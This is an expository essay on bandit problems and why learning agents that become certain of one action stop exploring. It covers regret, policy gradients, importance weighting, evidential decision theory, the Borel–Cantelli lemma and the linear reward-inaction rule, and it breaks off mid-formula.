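# Why agents that become certain of their own actions stop learning, and how to keep them exploring

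## Learning only from the action taken

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions whose average rewards it does not know. In each round it takes one action, receives a reward, and uses that reward to adjust its later choices. It never finds out what rewards the other actions would have given in that round.

William R. Thompson introduced problems of this kind in 1933 with medical trials in mind. A doctor who prescribes one drug learns how the patient responds to it, but not how the same patient would have responded to another. In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who studied learning in animals and then in people, had people play a machine with two levers, each with its own unknown payoffs. The machine became known as a "two-armed bandit", after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine, and gave these problems their name. Researchers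 still call actions "arms". Large technology companies now use bandit algorithms to choose news items, advertisements and prices.

An agent that learns only from the action it takes can make mistakes that more experience does not correct. If it starts taking the same action every time, it gets no further evidence about the other actions, so it keeps any false beliefs it has about them.

### What the agent gets to see

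Some repeated choices reveal more than others about the actions not taken. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, compares three cases. A news site that shows each visitor one headline sees whether the visitor clicks on it, but learns nothing about the headlines it did not show. This is called bandit feedback. An investor who puts a dollar into one stock each morning can see that evening how every other stock did, which is full feedback. A shop that sets the price of an app falls in between, because a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower price, and a customer who doesn't buy would also have refused any higher price.

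The investor can pick badly every morning and still find out that the picks were bad, whereas the news site can find out that a headline was a bad choice only by showing a different one. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a step-by-step protocol for each situation. The protocols have the same goal and differ only in the step where the learner observes payoffs. With full feedback it observes the payoffs of all the actions, and with bandit feedback it observes only the payoff of the action it took.

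A *policy* is the rule that sets the agent's probability of taking each action in a given round. This probability is called the *action probability*. It may depend on the situation, as when a news site favours different headlines for visitors from different places. Some policies give one action a probability of one. *Exploration* means taking an action that does not currently look best in order to observe its results.

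The basic bandit problem makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that an action affects only the current round's reward, whereas in reinforcement learning more broadly it can also change the situation the agent faces next. The second is that one action's payoffs carry no information about another's. When they do, as with the shop's prices, an agent can learn a little about actions it does not take.

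### Two actions and an unlucky start

Suppose there are two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the reward is 0. These probabilities never change, and each reward is independent of the others. The *gap*, written Δ, is the best action's average reward minus another action's, so here Δ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The agent doesn't know any of these numbers.

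The agent tries each action once, keeps a running average of the reward from each, and from then on always takes the action with the higher average.

With probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, A pays on its first try and B does not. A's average is then 1 and B's is 0, so the agent takes A. If A fails this time, its average drops to 1/2, which is still above 0. After n further rounds in which A has paid k times, A's average is (1 + k)/(1 + n), which can get close to 0 but never reach it. B's average stays at 0 because only taking B could change it, so the agent never takes B again.

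After a thousand more rounds, this agent's average for A will be close to the true 0.6. Its estimate for B will still be 0, which is 0.8 too low and based on a single observation.

*Regret* measures what this costs. It is the total reward lost by not taking the best action on every round, and Slivkins writes it as

R(T) = μ\* · T − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)),

where T is the number of rounds, μ\* is the average reward of the best action and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the action taken in round t. Because the formula uses each action's true average and ignores the payoffs that happened to come up, it charges the agent for its choices and leaves luck out. Over 1,000 further rounds the agent collects 600 on average, where B would have brought 800. Its regret is 200. If one simulated the two totals, the difference between them would vary around 200 with a standard deviation of 20, so good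 fortune is very unlikely to hide the loss. Over 10,000 rounds the regret is 2,000. It grows in proportion to time, which is as fast as regret can grow.

The agent is in a state of *lock-in*: it takes the other actions only finitely often, so nothing ever corrects its errors about them. Lock-in does not always reduce the agent's reward. With probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, A fails and B succeeds on their first tries, and the same rule then keeps the agent on B for good. This agent is also wrong, since it rates A at 0 when the true value is 0.6, but the error does no harm because B is the better action. Neither the lucky agent nor the unlucky one can tell from its own record which it is, because the two records look much alike, each with a long history of decent rewards from one action and a single failure from the other.

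In the remaining runs the first tries end in a tie, and some of these runs also finish on A. If neither action pays at first and the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, it stays permanently with whichever action pays first, which is A with probability 3/7. So 0.12 is a lower bound on the chance of locking in on the worse action. Averages over many runs also obscure how much a locked-in agent can expect to lose. The 0.12 branch adds 0.12 × 200 = 24 to the expected regret over 1,000 rounds, but each agent in that branch has an expected loss of 200.

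The example does not depend on these numbers. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a similar one, in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. An agent that tries each action once and then always picks the one with the higher average reward gets stuck on the first action with probability 1/4.

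The agent judged B on a single try, but this haste would do little harm if it could see both payoffs in every round. Suppose it has the same bad start, with A at 1 and B at 0, and still follows the higher average. It begins by taking A. In each round, B pays and A does not with probability 0.32, and the reverse happens with probability 0.12, so B gains an average of 0.2 of a payoff on A per round. On average, B draws level after five rounds and takes the lead after ten. It may fall behind again, but the expected number of rounds in which A is ahead or level is at most 13, however long the run. Even if the agent takes A in all of those rounds, its expected loss is at most 13 × 0.2 = 2.6. With bandit feedback, the loss was 200 after 1,000 rounds and rising.

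Foster and Rakhlin also conclude from their version that the failure comes from partial feedback rather than from data arriving one round at a time. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) states the contrast more generally. When each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, choosing the action with the highest average reward keeps regret below a constant, however long the run, if the agent sees every action's reward, but regret grows linearly if it sees only the reward of the action it took.

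The condition about fixed distributions matters because without it, a rule with no randomness can do badly even when the agent sees every action's payoff. Hartline also considers an adversary who sets the payoffs and can predict the agent's choices. Against such a rule, the adversary gives 0 to the action the agent is about to take and 1 to all the others, so the agent loses at least half a payoff per round on average compared with the best single action. This is a reason to randomise even when no evidence is missing. In the example with A and B, there is no adversary, and all the harm comes from missing evidence.

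### Three things that "certain" can mean

Saying that the agent stuck on A has become certain that A is best mixes up three conditions that can occur separately.

Being certain *which action is best* is a belief about rewards, and evidence can support it well or badly. Strictly speaking, the stuck agent has no such belief, because its rule compares two averages without accounting for how reliable they are. Reliability is often expressed as a confidence radius, a margin around the observed average within which the true average very probably lies. Slivkins uses the radius √(2 log T / n) for an action that the agent has taken n times, in a problem lasting T rounds. For B, with one try and about 1,000 rounds, the radius is roughly 3.7. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the margin extends well past both ends of the possible range, and the agent has learned almost nothing about B's true average.

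An agent can also be certain *which action it will take*. This certainty concerns its policy or its prediction of its own behaviour. It need not involve any view about which action is best, and it need not stop the agent from exploring. UCB1, an algorithm that Slivkins describes, adds the confidence radius to each action's average payoff and takes the action with the highest sum. It uses no randomness, so anyone with the record of past payoffs, including the agent, can work out its next choice. After the unlucky start, A scores 1 + 3.7 and B scores 0 + 3.7, so UCB1 takes A. This second try shrinks A's radius to about 2.6. Even if A's payoff is 1 again, its score falls to 3.6, below B's 3.7, and UCB1 takes B in the next round. The agent returns to B despite its earlier payoff of 0, even though one action had probability one at every step.

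Finally, an agent can *in fact always take* one action, whatever it believes about rewards or about itself. Explore-First, another algorithm in Slivkins, tries every action a fixed number of times and then takes the one with the best average in all remaining rounds. With fifty tries of each action in the example, A has the best average in about 1 run in 100, and Explore-First then takes A in every remaining round. Whoever chose fifty tries accepted that risk, and nobody needs to be sure that the chosen action is the right one. An agent can also take the same action every round without having a settled policy. If it gives B a probability of 0.001 in every round, it is never certain what it will do next, but the chance that it takes A in all of 1,000 rounds is still 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.37.

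An ordinary bandit learner sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes. However confident or unsure it is that A is best, it keeps learning about B only if it takes B from time to time. Certainty about its next action harms its learning when the same action is certain round after round, as happens with the agent that follows the higher average but not with UCB1. Agents that choose by reasoning about their own predicted behaviour are a harder case, because certainty about the next action can interfere with the reasoning itself.

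The usual remedy is to keep every action's probability strictly between zero and one, so that the agent keeps taking each action occasionally and observing its reward. Later sections cover whether this is enough and what its drawbacks are.

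## Why learning stops at probability zero or one

The agent in the example with A and B went wrong because it kept an average for each action and one of the averages stopped changing. Other agents don't keep averages. Some adjust their action probabilities directly after each reward, and others calculate the reward they expect given that they take each action, then compare the results. These agents also stop learning when an action's probability reaches zero or one, but for different reasons, so a fix that works for one kind of agent can fail for another.

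### An average that stops changing

An averaging agent stores two numbers for each action: n, the number of times it has taken the action, and Q, the average reward so far. When it takes the action again and receives a reward r, the new average is

Q + (r − Q) / (n + 1).

Without a new reward there is no correction, so B's average stays at its last value once the agent stops taking B.

The agent would return to B if A's average dropped below B's, but after the unlucky start this is impossible because B's average is 0. Had B's average been 0.5, a few early failures could have taken A's average below it, and the agent would have tried B again. Such a return becomes less likely with time, because each further reward moves A's average less. Slivkins sets an exercise about an agent that tries each action a fixed number of times and then follows the higher average. The task is to prove that, with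 probability at least proportional to Δ, the agent never tries the better action again. (The initial tries have to be few compared with 1/Δ², or they would usually reveal the better action.) In the proof, B's average starts out more than Δ below A's true average, and the rest bounds the chance that A's average never falls that far.

More alternatives make an early mistake more likely. Suppose the agent tries each of several actions once, and every reward is 0 or 1. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves that if any of these tries succeeds, the agent never again takes an action that failed. If B succeeds with probability 0.8 and each of nine other actions with probability 0.6, the agent discards B with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.4⁹), which is almost exactly 0.2, compared with 0.12 when A was the only alternative.

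The errors that survive are mostly underestimates, because an agent takes an action it overrates and corrects the estimate, but avoids an action it underrates. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* discusses this asymmetry as the "hot stove effect". Suppose the agent knows that its only alternative to B always pays 0.5. In one run out of five, B fails on the first try and the agent leaves it with an estimate of 0. In the other runs, B's estimate ends up either at the true 0.8 or stuck somewhere below 0.5. Over many runs the final estimate therefore averages at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Denrell extends the argument to learners that take a disappointing action less often instead of dropping it.

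An agent that starts with a prior belief about each action and updates it by Bayes' rule has the same problem, because its belief about B still changes only when it takes B. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) note in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* that Bayesian agents who always choose the action with the highest expected reward get stuck in the same way.

### Adjustments that shrink to zero

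A *softmax policy* gives each action a score, θ, and makes the action probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. With two actions, the probability of B is

π = exp(θ_B) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)).

A *policy gradient* method moves the scores in the direction that it estimates will raise the expected reward. *Small steps no more* (2025) describes the simplest version for bandit problems. After taking an action that had probability p and receiving a reward R, the agent raises that action's score by η(1 − p)R, where the learning rate η sets the step size. It lowers the score of each other action by ηqR, where q is that action's probability.

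What happens to B's score in one round? With probability π the agent takes B, and the score rises by η(1 − π)μ_B on average, where μ_B is B's average reward. With probability 1 − π it takes A, and B's score falls by ηπμ_A on average. The expected change is therefore

π · η(1 − π)μ_B − (1 − π) · ηπμ_A = ηπ(1 − π)(μ_B − μ_A) = ηπ(1 − π)Δ.

This is positive whenever π is strictly between zero and one, so on average the agent moves towards the better action, B. It is zero when π is zero or one. At π = 1 that does no harm, because the agent already takes B every time, but at π = 0 the agent takes A every time and has no tendency to switch.

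At π = 0, every individual step is zero, not just the average step. A's score changes by η(1 − 1)R and B's by η · 0 · R, whatever R is. If A's rewards collapsed, the averaging agent would leave A once its average for A fell below its average for B, but the policy-gradient agent would keep choosing A.

A softmax policy with finite scores never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, except through rounding. In practice, though, learning becomes very slow when the probability is close to zero. With Δ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, B's score rises by an expected 0.005 per round when π is 0.5, but by only about 0.00002 when π is 0.001. A gap of only 6.9 between the scores produces a probability that low.

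The policy's expected reward is πμ_B + (1 − π)μ_A, and its slope with respect to B's score is exactly π(1 − π)Δ. The factor π(1 − π) comes from the softmax formula. When π is close to zero, even a sizeable change in the score hardly changes how often the agent chooses B, so the slope is nearly zero. An agent that knew both averages perfectly and climbed this slope would move just as slowly, so the cause is not missing evidence, unlike with the averaging agent. The same factor also slows the approach to certainty, which is why some policy-gradient methods get stuck on a worse action and others eventually leave it.

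### Dividing a reward by the action's probability

An agent that rarely takes B could try to make up for this by giving the few results more weight. *Importance weighting* does so by dividing an observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it. In a round where the agent takes B, its estimate of B's reward is R/π, and in every other round the estimate is 0. On average this gives

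π · (μ_B/π) + (1 − π) · 0 = μ_B,

which is the right answer for every π above zero, however small. At π = 0 the formula calls for a division by zero, and there is no reward to divide. An agent that simply wrote down 0 in every round would get an average of 0, whatever B was worth.

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy when B's probability π is close to zero. If π is 0.001, the estimate is 1,000 in the few rounds when the agent takes B and gets a reward of 1, and 0 in all others. For rewards of 0 or 1, the variance of a single round's estimate is μ_B/π − μ_B². The table uses the running example, with μ_B = 0.8, Δ = 0.2 and η = 0.1.

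| Probability of B | Expected rise in B's score per round | Standard deviation of one weighted estimate | Rounds needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 2.7 | 736 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 8.9 | about 7,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 28 | about 80,000 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | no number is enough |

The policy-gradient rule above already contains importance weighting, as *Small steps no more* explains. The slope for B's score includes a factor π that cancels the division by π, so the rule has no fraction and its steps stay moderate, but B's results remain just as rare.

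The division remains when someone uses one policy's records to estimate how another would have done. Suppose a news site showed headline B to 1% of its visitors and wants to know what would happen if it showed B to half of them. Each click on B counts 0.5/0.01 = 50 times, and the variance contains the square of this weight, 2,500. According to *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023), such estimates are right on average provided that every action the new policy might take in a given situation had a positive probability under the old policy in the same situation.

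Medical studies usually compare treated patients with untreated ones, so they need records of both. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) therefore requires the probability of treatment, given a patient's characteristics, to lie strictly between zero and one. If doctors treat every patient of a certain type, there are no untreated patients of that type to compare them with.

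Statisticians can stabilize estimates when some probabilities are tiny, for example by capping the weights or leaving out the cases with the smallest probabilities. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that these fixes typically change the population that the estimate describes, or avoid definite claims about the cases with no records. They don't help someone who wants to know about those cases.

### Zero divided by zero

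In evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own action as a piece of evidence. For each action it asks what reward it would expect on learning that it had taken that action, and it takes the action with the highest answer. The answer is a *conditional expectation*. For rewards of 0 or 1 the usual definition is

E[reward | B] = P(B and a reward of 1) / P(B).

If the agent is certain that it will not take B, this fraction becomes 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent has no figure for B to compare with A's.

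In *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) describes an agent that knows all the odds. The agent will get $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. It can leave the coin fair, or load it so that tails has a probability of 3/4. Leaving it fair is worth $3 on average and loading it is worth $2, so a perfectly rational agent leaves it fair. But an agent that knows it is perfectly rational can work this out in advance, and will give loading a probability of zero. The chance of heads given loading is then undefined, so the agent can no longer compare the two options, and it loses its grounds for being certain that it will leave the coin fair.

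One reply is that no real agent is perfectly rational, so there is always some chance of a slip and the denominator is never zero. Pruss, in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* (2026), doubts that this is enough. Someone choosing between a donut and a year of torture may well have no chance of picking the torture, yet the choice looks rational. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Good's theorem, usually read as the claim that further information never makes a perfectly rational agent's choice worse in expectation. That reading requires an agent that is certain to maximise expected utility, and for that agent the comparison is undefined.

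A deeper reply is that the fraction doesn't define conditional probability. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, asks for the chance that a random point on a perfect globe lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator. The answer is surely 1/2, though the equator has no area and so has probability zero. Hájek also cites several philosophers who hold that a person deciding what to do need not, or even cannot, assign probabilities to the options. On this view the chance of heads given loading is 1/4, because that is how the loaded coin behaves. This seems right for Pruss's coin, where the problem gives the number, but in a bandit problem the agent has to learn it.

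### Defined but untested

*Popper functions*, named after Karl Popper, put Hájek's proposal into mathematical form. They take conditional probabilities as the starting point and do not define them as fractions. One of their axioms implies that, for any event X,

P(X and B) = P(X | B) · P(B).

When P(B) is positive, dividing both sides by it gives the familiar fraction. When P(B) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = P(X | B) · 0, which is true for any value of P(X | B). The agent now has a number for B and can make its comparison, but this equation doesn't restrict that number.

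*Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* (Pruss, 2015) shows how little an agent's other beliefs constrain its beliefs conditional on events of probability zero. Given any two Popper functions defined on the same events, we can use the first for all conditions to which it assigns positive probability and the second for all other conditions, and the result is again a Popper function. An agent with 10,000 rounds of experience of A could therefore expect a reward of 0, 0.8 or 1 from B without changing any of its other beliefs. As long as it never takes B, it gets no result that could show which expectation is right.

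So a Popper function removes the 0/0, but the lock-in remains. *Musings on Exploration* points out that an agent's guesses about an action can stay arbitrarily bad if the agent is certain not to take it. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, an agent takes $5 when it could have $10 because it has an absurd belief about what would happen if it took the $10.

Philosophers disagree about how much to expect from such conditional probabilities. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, accepts conditioning on an event that has probability zero but could still happen, as in the equator case, and is sceptical about conditioning on something already ruled out. Easwaran also holds that evidential decision theory needs a probability for each state of the world given every act open to the agent. An agent still considering B therefore needs probabilities conditional on B, even if it has good reason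 to expect that it will choose A.

### Being unsure without exploring

The agent could avoid giving any action probability zero by staying slightly unsure what it will do. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, because the agent could not consider taking an action with probability zero. Their theory nevertheless uses deterministic policies, a mismatch they accept because they study planning with a model the agent already has. For planning, the mismatch may do no harm.

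For learning, it achieves nothing. Suppose the agent believes that it takes B with probability 0.01, and that B would then pay with some probability x. Its conditional expectation is

(0.01 · x) / 0.01 = x.

The 0.01 cancels, leaving x, the guess the agent put in. If the agent never takes B, x stays a guess. The agent's record of actions is also evidence against the 0.01. An agent that really took B in 1% of rounds would take A a thousand times in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so an agent that learns about itself from its own behaviour should soon lower the figure. An agent that does take B in 1% of rounds tries it ten times on average over 1,000 rounds, enough to bring an estimate stuck at 0 to somewhere near 0.8.

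This difference came up in the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), a post by abramdemski and Scott Garrabrant in the Embedded Agency series, which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Gurkenglas suggested that an inconsequential "grain of uncertainty" would deal with the five-and-ten problem if the agent chose among probabilities that were never zero. Garrabrant answered that this was really a grain of exploration, since the agent would then sometimes take the other action. Garrabrant added that uncertainty alone would make things worse, because it would not be justified.

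Gurkenglas then made the probability infinitesimal, smaller than every positive real number, so that the exploratory action never happens and serves only to avoid dividing by zero. Garrabrant compared this to giving the agent an endless string of private random bits and having it explore only if every bit is 0. If the bits affect nothing except the agent's choice, the agent can consider what would follow from each action. But both that condition and the behaviour of the world in a case that never occurs must be assumed. The infinitesimal lets an agent use what it already knows about B but cannot provide any observations of B.

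Even a positive probability gives a poor estimate if it is very small. *Musings on Exploration* notes that errors in the numerator grow when the agent divides by a small number. An error of 0.001 in P(B and a reward of 1) shifts the estimate by 0.1 when P(B) is 0.01, and by 1, the whole range of possible rewards, when P(B) is 0.001.

The reason the agent might take B also matters. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware. Given that it takes this action, the agent should expect to be damaged and to need a costly reset, so the best action looks bad. This conditional expectation is well defined and may accurately predict what would follow such a disturbance, but it doesn't measure what the agent would gain by choosing the action deliberately.

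### When certainty does no harm

With full feedback, an averaging agent that always takes the same action still learns about the others, as the investor does. Full feedback helps the policy-gradient agent less. It makes the agent's estimate of the slope more precise, but the slope itself is close to zero when π is near zero.

An agent that already has a correct model of its world has nothing to learn from trying B. A chess program that knows the rules can reject a losing move without playing it. Everitt and colleagues describe choice in a known environment as a plain calculation of expected utility, provided that the environment is separate from the agent and has no other information about the agent. That condition matters when Pruss, in the comments under the coin example, adds a one-cent bonus for being perfectly rational by nature. You can't tell from a model of the coin alone whether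 loading it is now worth $2.01, because the agent's nature guarantees the bonus, or $2.00, because a perfectly rational agent would not load it.

Certainty can also be harmless when the results of one action carry information about another. Suppose the agent knows that one of its two actions has an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.8, but not which is which. If A is the worse action and the agent settles on it, A's observed average approaches 0.6, and the agent can infer that B is better without taking B again. Now suppose it knows that A's average reward is 0.6 and B's is either 0.4 or 0.8. If B fails on the first try, 0.4 looks more likely, so the agent switches to A. A's rewards are the same in both cases, so they give the agent no information about B. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) calls an action like A a decoy, and proves that an agent that always takes the action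 that looks best can stay on a decoy permanently. The agent can escape only if the worse action's rewards reveal that it is worse.

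## Testing whether positive probabilities are enough

A probability can stay above zero forever and still shrink so fast that the agent takes the action only a few times, or never. Keeping every action's probability positive therefore does not rule out lock-in. Whether the agent keeps trying an action depends on the sum of that action's probabilities over all rounds.

### Two schedules that never reach zero

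Suppose an agent takes A in round 1. From round 2 on it takes B with probability 1/t² in round t, whatever has happened before, and otherwise takes A. The chance that it avoids B in round t is

1 − 1/t² = ((t − 1)/t) · ((t + 1)/t).

To find the chance that it avoids B in every round from 2 to T, multiply these factors together. The first parts are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product is 1/T. The second parts are 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, and their product is (T + 1)/2. Everything else cancels, which leaves

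(1/T) · ((T + 1)/2) = (T + 1)/(2T).

As T grows, this approaches 1/2, so in half of all runs the agent never takes B, even though B has positive probability in every round after the first.

The other half of the runs also end in lock-in, because every run eventually takes B for the last time. By the same cancellation, the chance of never taking B after round m is m/(m + 1), which is already 99% at m = 100.

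Now suppose the agent chooses B in round t with probability 1/t. The chance of avoiding B in round t is (t − 1)/t, and the chance of avoiding it from round 2 to round T is 1/T, which goes to zero as T grows. The chance of avoiding B from round m + 1 to round T is m/T, which also goes to zero, so after any round m the agent will choose B again with probability 1.

Starting from round 2, the sum of the probabilities 1/t² never exceeds 0.645, while the sum of the probabilities 1/t grows without limit as the run gets longer.

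### Adding up the probabilities

The Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, generalizes this difference. If the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, only finitely many of the events happen, because the sum is also the expected number that happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, infinitely many happen. *Unit 9*, a set of Harvard University lecture notes, proves the infinite case using the fact that 1 − p is at most exp(−p). The chance that none of the events happens is therefore at most exp(−sum), which is zero when the sum is infinite.

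A learning agent's choices are not independent, because its probabilities depend on the rewards it has already received. An agent could toss a coin before the first round, then take B in every round if the coin lands heads and never take B if it lands tails. Before the toss, B has a probability of 1/2 in every round, so these probabilities sum to infinity, yet in half of the runs the agent never takes B.

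The *extended Borel–Cantelli lemma* deals with this by using a different probability. Let p_t be the probability that the agent takes B in round t, given everything that happened before that round. Then, apart from a set of runs with total probability zero,

{the agent takes B infinitely often} = {p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … = ∞}.

The agent takes an action infinitely often exactly when the action's probabilities over all rounds sum to infinity. This sum can differ from run to run. For the coin-tossing agent, it is infinite after heads, when the agent takes the action infinitely often, and zero after tails, when the agent never takes it.

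The lemma holds because the number of times the agent has taken B, minus the running total of p_t, behaves like a player's winnings in a fair game with bounded stakes. With probability one, such winnings either converge to a finite value or swing without limit in both directions. If the count stayed finite while the total grew without bound, or the reverse, the winnings would be unbounded in only one direction, which has probability zero.

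An agent is therefore locked out of an action in exactly the runs where the action's probabilities have a finite sum. An agent that gives B a probability of at least 0.001 in every round passes this test, since the sum grows by at least 1 every 1,000 rounds. The test doesn't help with UCB1, which uses no randomness, because each p_t is zero or one and the sum just counts how often the agent takes the action.

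### The linear reward-inaction rule

The oldest learning rule that fails the test is the *linear reward-inaction rule*, which comes from psychology. Engineers gave it that name because a reward changes the action probabilities and a failure leaves them unchanged. Norman (1968), in *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers*, analysed it as a model of how a learner chooses between two responses. Shapiro and Narendra independently introduced it in engineering for *learning automata*, simple devices that adjust the probabilities of their actions in response to rewards.

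Take the two actions from the earlier example, where A pays with probability μ_A = 0.6 and B pays with probability μ_B = 0.8. The agent keeps no averages. It stores only π, its current probability of taking B, and a step size γ between zero and one. After each round it changes π as follows:

- If it took B and B paid, π becomes π + γ(1 − π).
- If it took A and A paid, π becomes π − γπ.
- If the action it took did not pay, π stays the same.

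With γ = 0.1 and π = 0.5, a payoff from B raises π to 0.55 and a payoff from A lowers it to 0.45.

Both ends of the range are *absorbing*, meaning an agent that starts there stays there. At π = 0 the agent always takes A, and each payoff lowers π by γ · 0 = 0. At π = 1 it always takes B, and each payoff raises π by γ · (1 − 1) = 0. But an agent that starts strictly between the ends never reaches either one. A payoff from A multiplies π by 1 − γ, and a payoff from B multiplies 1 − π by 1 − γ, so neither π nor 1 − π ever becomes exactly zero.

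So B's probability, π, is always positive. But if the agent chooses A and gets a reward k times in a row, π falls to (1 − γ)ᵏ times its old value. Because π shrinks by a fixed factor each time, its sum over an endless run of these rewards is finite.

### A trap without noise

On average, the rule moves π in the right direction. The expected change in π is γπ(1 − π)Δ, which is the expression for B's score under the policy-gradient rule with γ in place of η, and it is positive whenever π is strictly between zero and one. An agent that followed this average exactly would always end up at π = 1. In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) suggest that this may be why people trusted the rule in practice. They also point out that nobody could run the averaged version without already knowing which action is better.

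Mathematicians call a point like π = 0 a *trap* because the process moves away from it on average but may still converge to it. Random noise usually prevents this convergence, just as constant shaking keeps a ball from staying balanced on top of a hill. Standard theorems prove that the process will not converge to the trap, provided that the noise there has a positive variance.

Here the variance at the trap must be zero, because π is a probability and random movement up and down at zero would sometimes make it negative. The variance of one step is at most γ²μ_Bπ(1 − π), so it goes to zero as π approaches either end. This makes the wrong end a *noiseless trap*, and the standard theorems do not apply to it.

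A numerical case shows how the agent can get stuck while the average points the other way. Let π = 0.001 and γ = 0.1. In about 60% of rounds A pays, and π falls to 0.0009. In about 1 round in 1,250 the agent takes B and B pays, and π jumps to about 0.1. The average change is slightly positive, but only because of that rare jump. As long as the jump does not come, π keeps shrinking and the jump becomes rarer still. If the agent takes only A from here on, B's probabilities have an expected sum of

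π/(γμ_A) = 0.001/0.06 ≈ 0.017.

The agent therefore has at most about 1 chance in 60 of ever taking B again.

### How often the rule fails

With a constant step size, Lamberton and colleagues prove, π always converges to zero or one, and it converges to the wrong end with positive probability. If x is the starting probability of the better action, the chance of failure is at least

(1 − x)^(1/(μ_A γ)).

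(The paper labels the worse action B, so the exponent there is 1/(p_B γ), where p_B is the worse action's success rate.)

The bound comes from counting only the runs in which the agent never takes B, not even once. Suppose first that A pays every time. The chance of taking A is 1 − x in the first round, 1 − (1 − γ)x in the second, 1 − (1 − γ)²x in the third, and so on. For any c between zero and one, 1 − cx is at least (1 − x)ᶜ. The product of all the chances is therefore at least 1 − x raised to the power

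1 + (1 − γ) + (1 − γ)² + … = 1/γ.

If A gives a reward only some of the time, π stays at each level for 1/μ_A rounds on average, which gives the agent more chances to take B and raises the exponent to 1/(μ_A γ).

Suppose that x = 0.5 and the worse action is rewarded half the time. At γ = 0.5 the exponent is 4, and the chance of failure is at least 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. At γ = 0.1 the exponent is 20, and the bound drops to about one in a million. The formula does not depend on how often the better action is rewarded, so these figures hold even if it is rewarded every time.

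The theorem gives only lower bounds, and the true chance of failure can be far higher, because many failing runs include a few tries of the better action. In the example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.8, if x = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the expected value of exp(−6.1π) never falls from one round to the next, whatever π is. This quantity starts at exp(−3.05), or about 0.047, and ends at 1 if the agent settles on A and at about 0.002 if it settles on B. Its final average must be at least 0.047, so the agent must settle on A in at least 4.5% of runs. With 5.49 in place of 6.1, the expected value never rises, and the same reasoning gives at most 6.0%. The true chance is therefore between 4.5% and 6.0%, while the theorem's lower bound is about 1 in 100,000.

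Lamberton and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance of failure,

2μ_B γ(1/x − 1) / (Δ(1 − γ)²),

which goes to zero with γ. Norman had already found that the less favourable response is unlikely to win when the learning rates are small. The table compares the two bounds with the calculation above, for x = 0.5 and success rates of 0.6 and 0.8.

| Step size γ | Lower bound (Lamberton and colleagues) | Chance of settling on A | Upper bound (Lamberton and colleagues) |
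|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 35–37% | above 100%, so no information |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | 4.5–6.0% | 99% |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 11 billion | 0.2–0.4% | 44% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 10⁵⁰ | less than 1 in 800 billion | 8% |

A small constant step makes failure very rare in this example, but the agent learns more slowly. If π followed its average path, it would take about 230 rounds to rise from 0.5 to 0.99 at γ = 0.1, and about 2,300 at γ = 0.01. No single value of γ is small enough for every problem. A narrower gap Δ makes failure more likely at the same step size, and the agent doesn't know Δ.

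### Step sizes that never fail

The agent can instead use a step size γ_n that shrinks from round to round. Shrinking helps only if it is fast enough. Lamberton and colleagues consider step sizes of the form

γ_n = (C/(n + C))^α, with C > 0 and 0 < α ≤ 1,

and show that the rule always finds the better action if and only if α = 1 and C is at most 1/μ_A, where μ_A is again the worse action's success rate. Steps that shrink like 1/√n can still fail.

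The summation test explains the condition. While the agent takes only A, B's probability is multiplied on average by 1 − μ_Aγ_n each round. With γ_n = C/(n + C), it shrinks like 1/n raised to the power Cμ_A. The sum of these probabilities is finite if the power is above 1 and infinite otherwise, just as the sum is finite for the schedule 1/t² and infinite for 1/t. In the example, μ_A is 0.6. With C = 1 the power is 0.6 and the agent always returns to B, but with C = 2 the power is 1.2 and it may not.

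C = 1 is safe in every problem because no success rate exceeds 1, so the agent can use the resulting step size, 1/(n + 1), without knowing anything about the payoffs. But the steps must not shrink much faster than this. If their sum is finite, π may settle between zero and one, and the agent then never commits to either action.

The 2004 paper left open the question of exactly which step sizes are safe. Lamberton and Pagès (2008), in *How fast is the bandit?*, answered it for steps that never increase and whose squares have a finite sum. Such a rule can fail exactly when the products

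(1 − μ_Aγ₁)(1 − μ_Aγ₂)…(1 − μ_Aγ_n)

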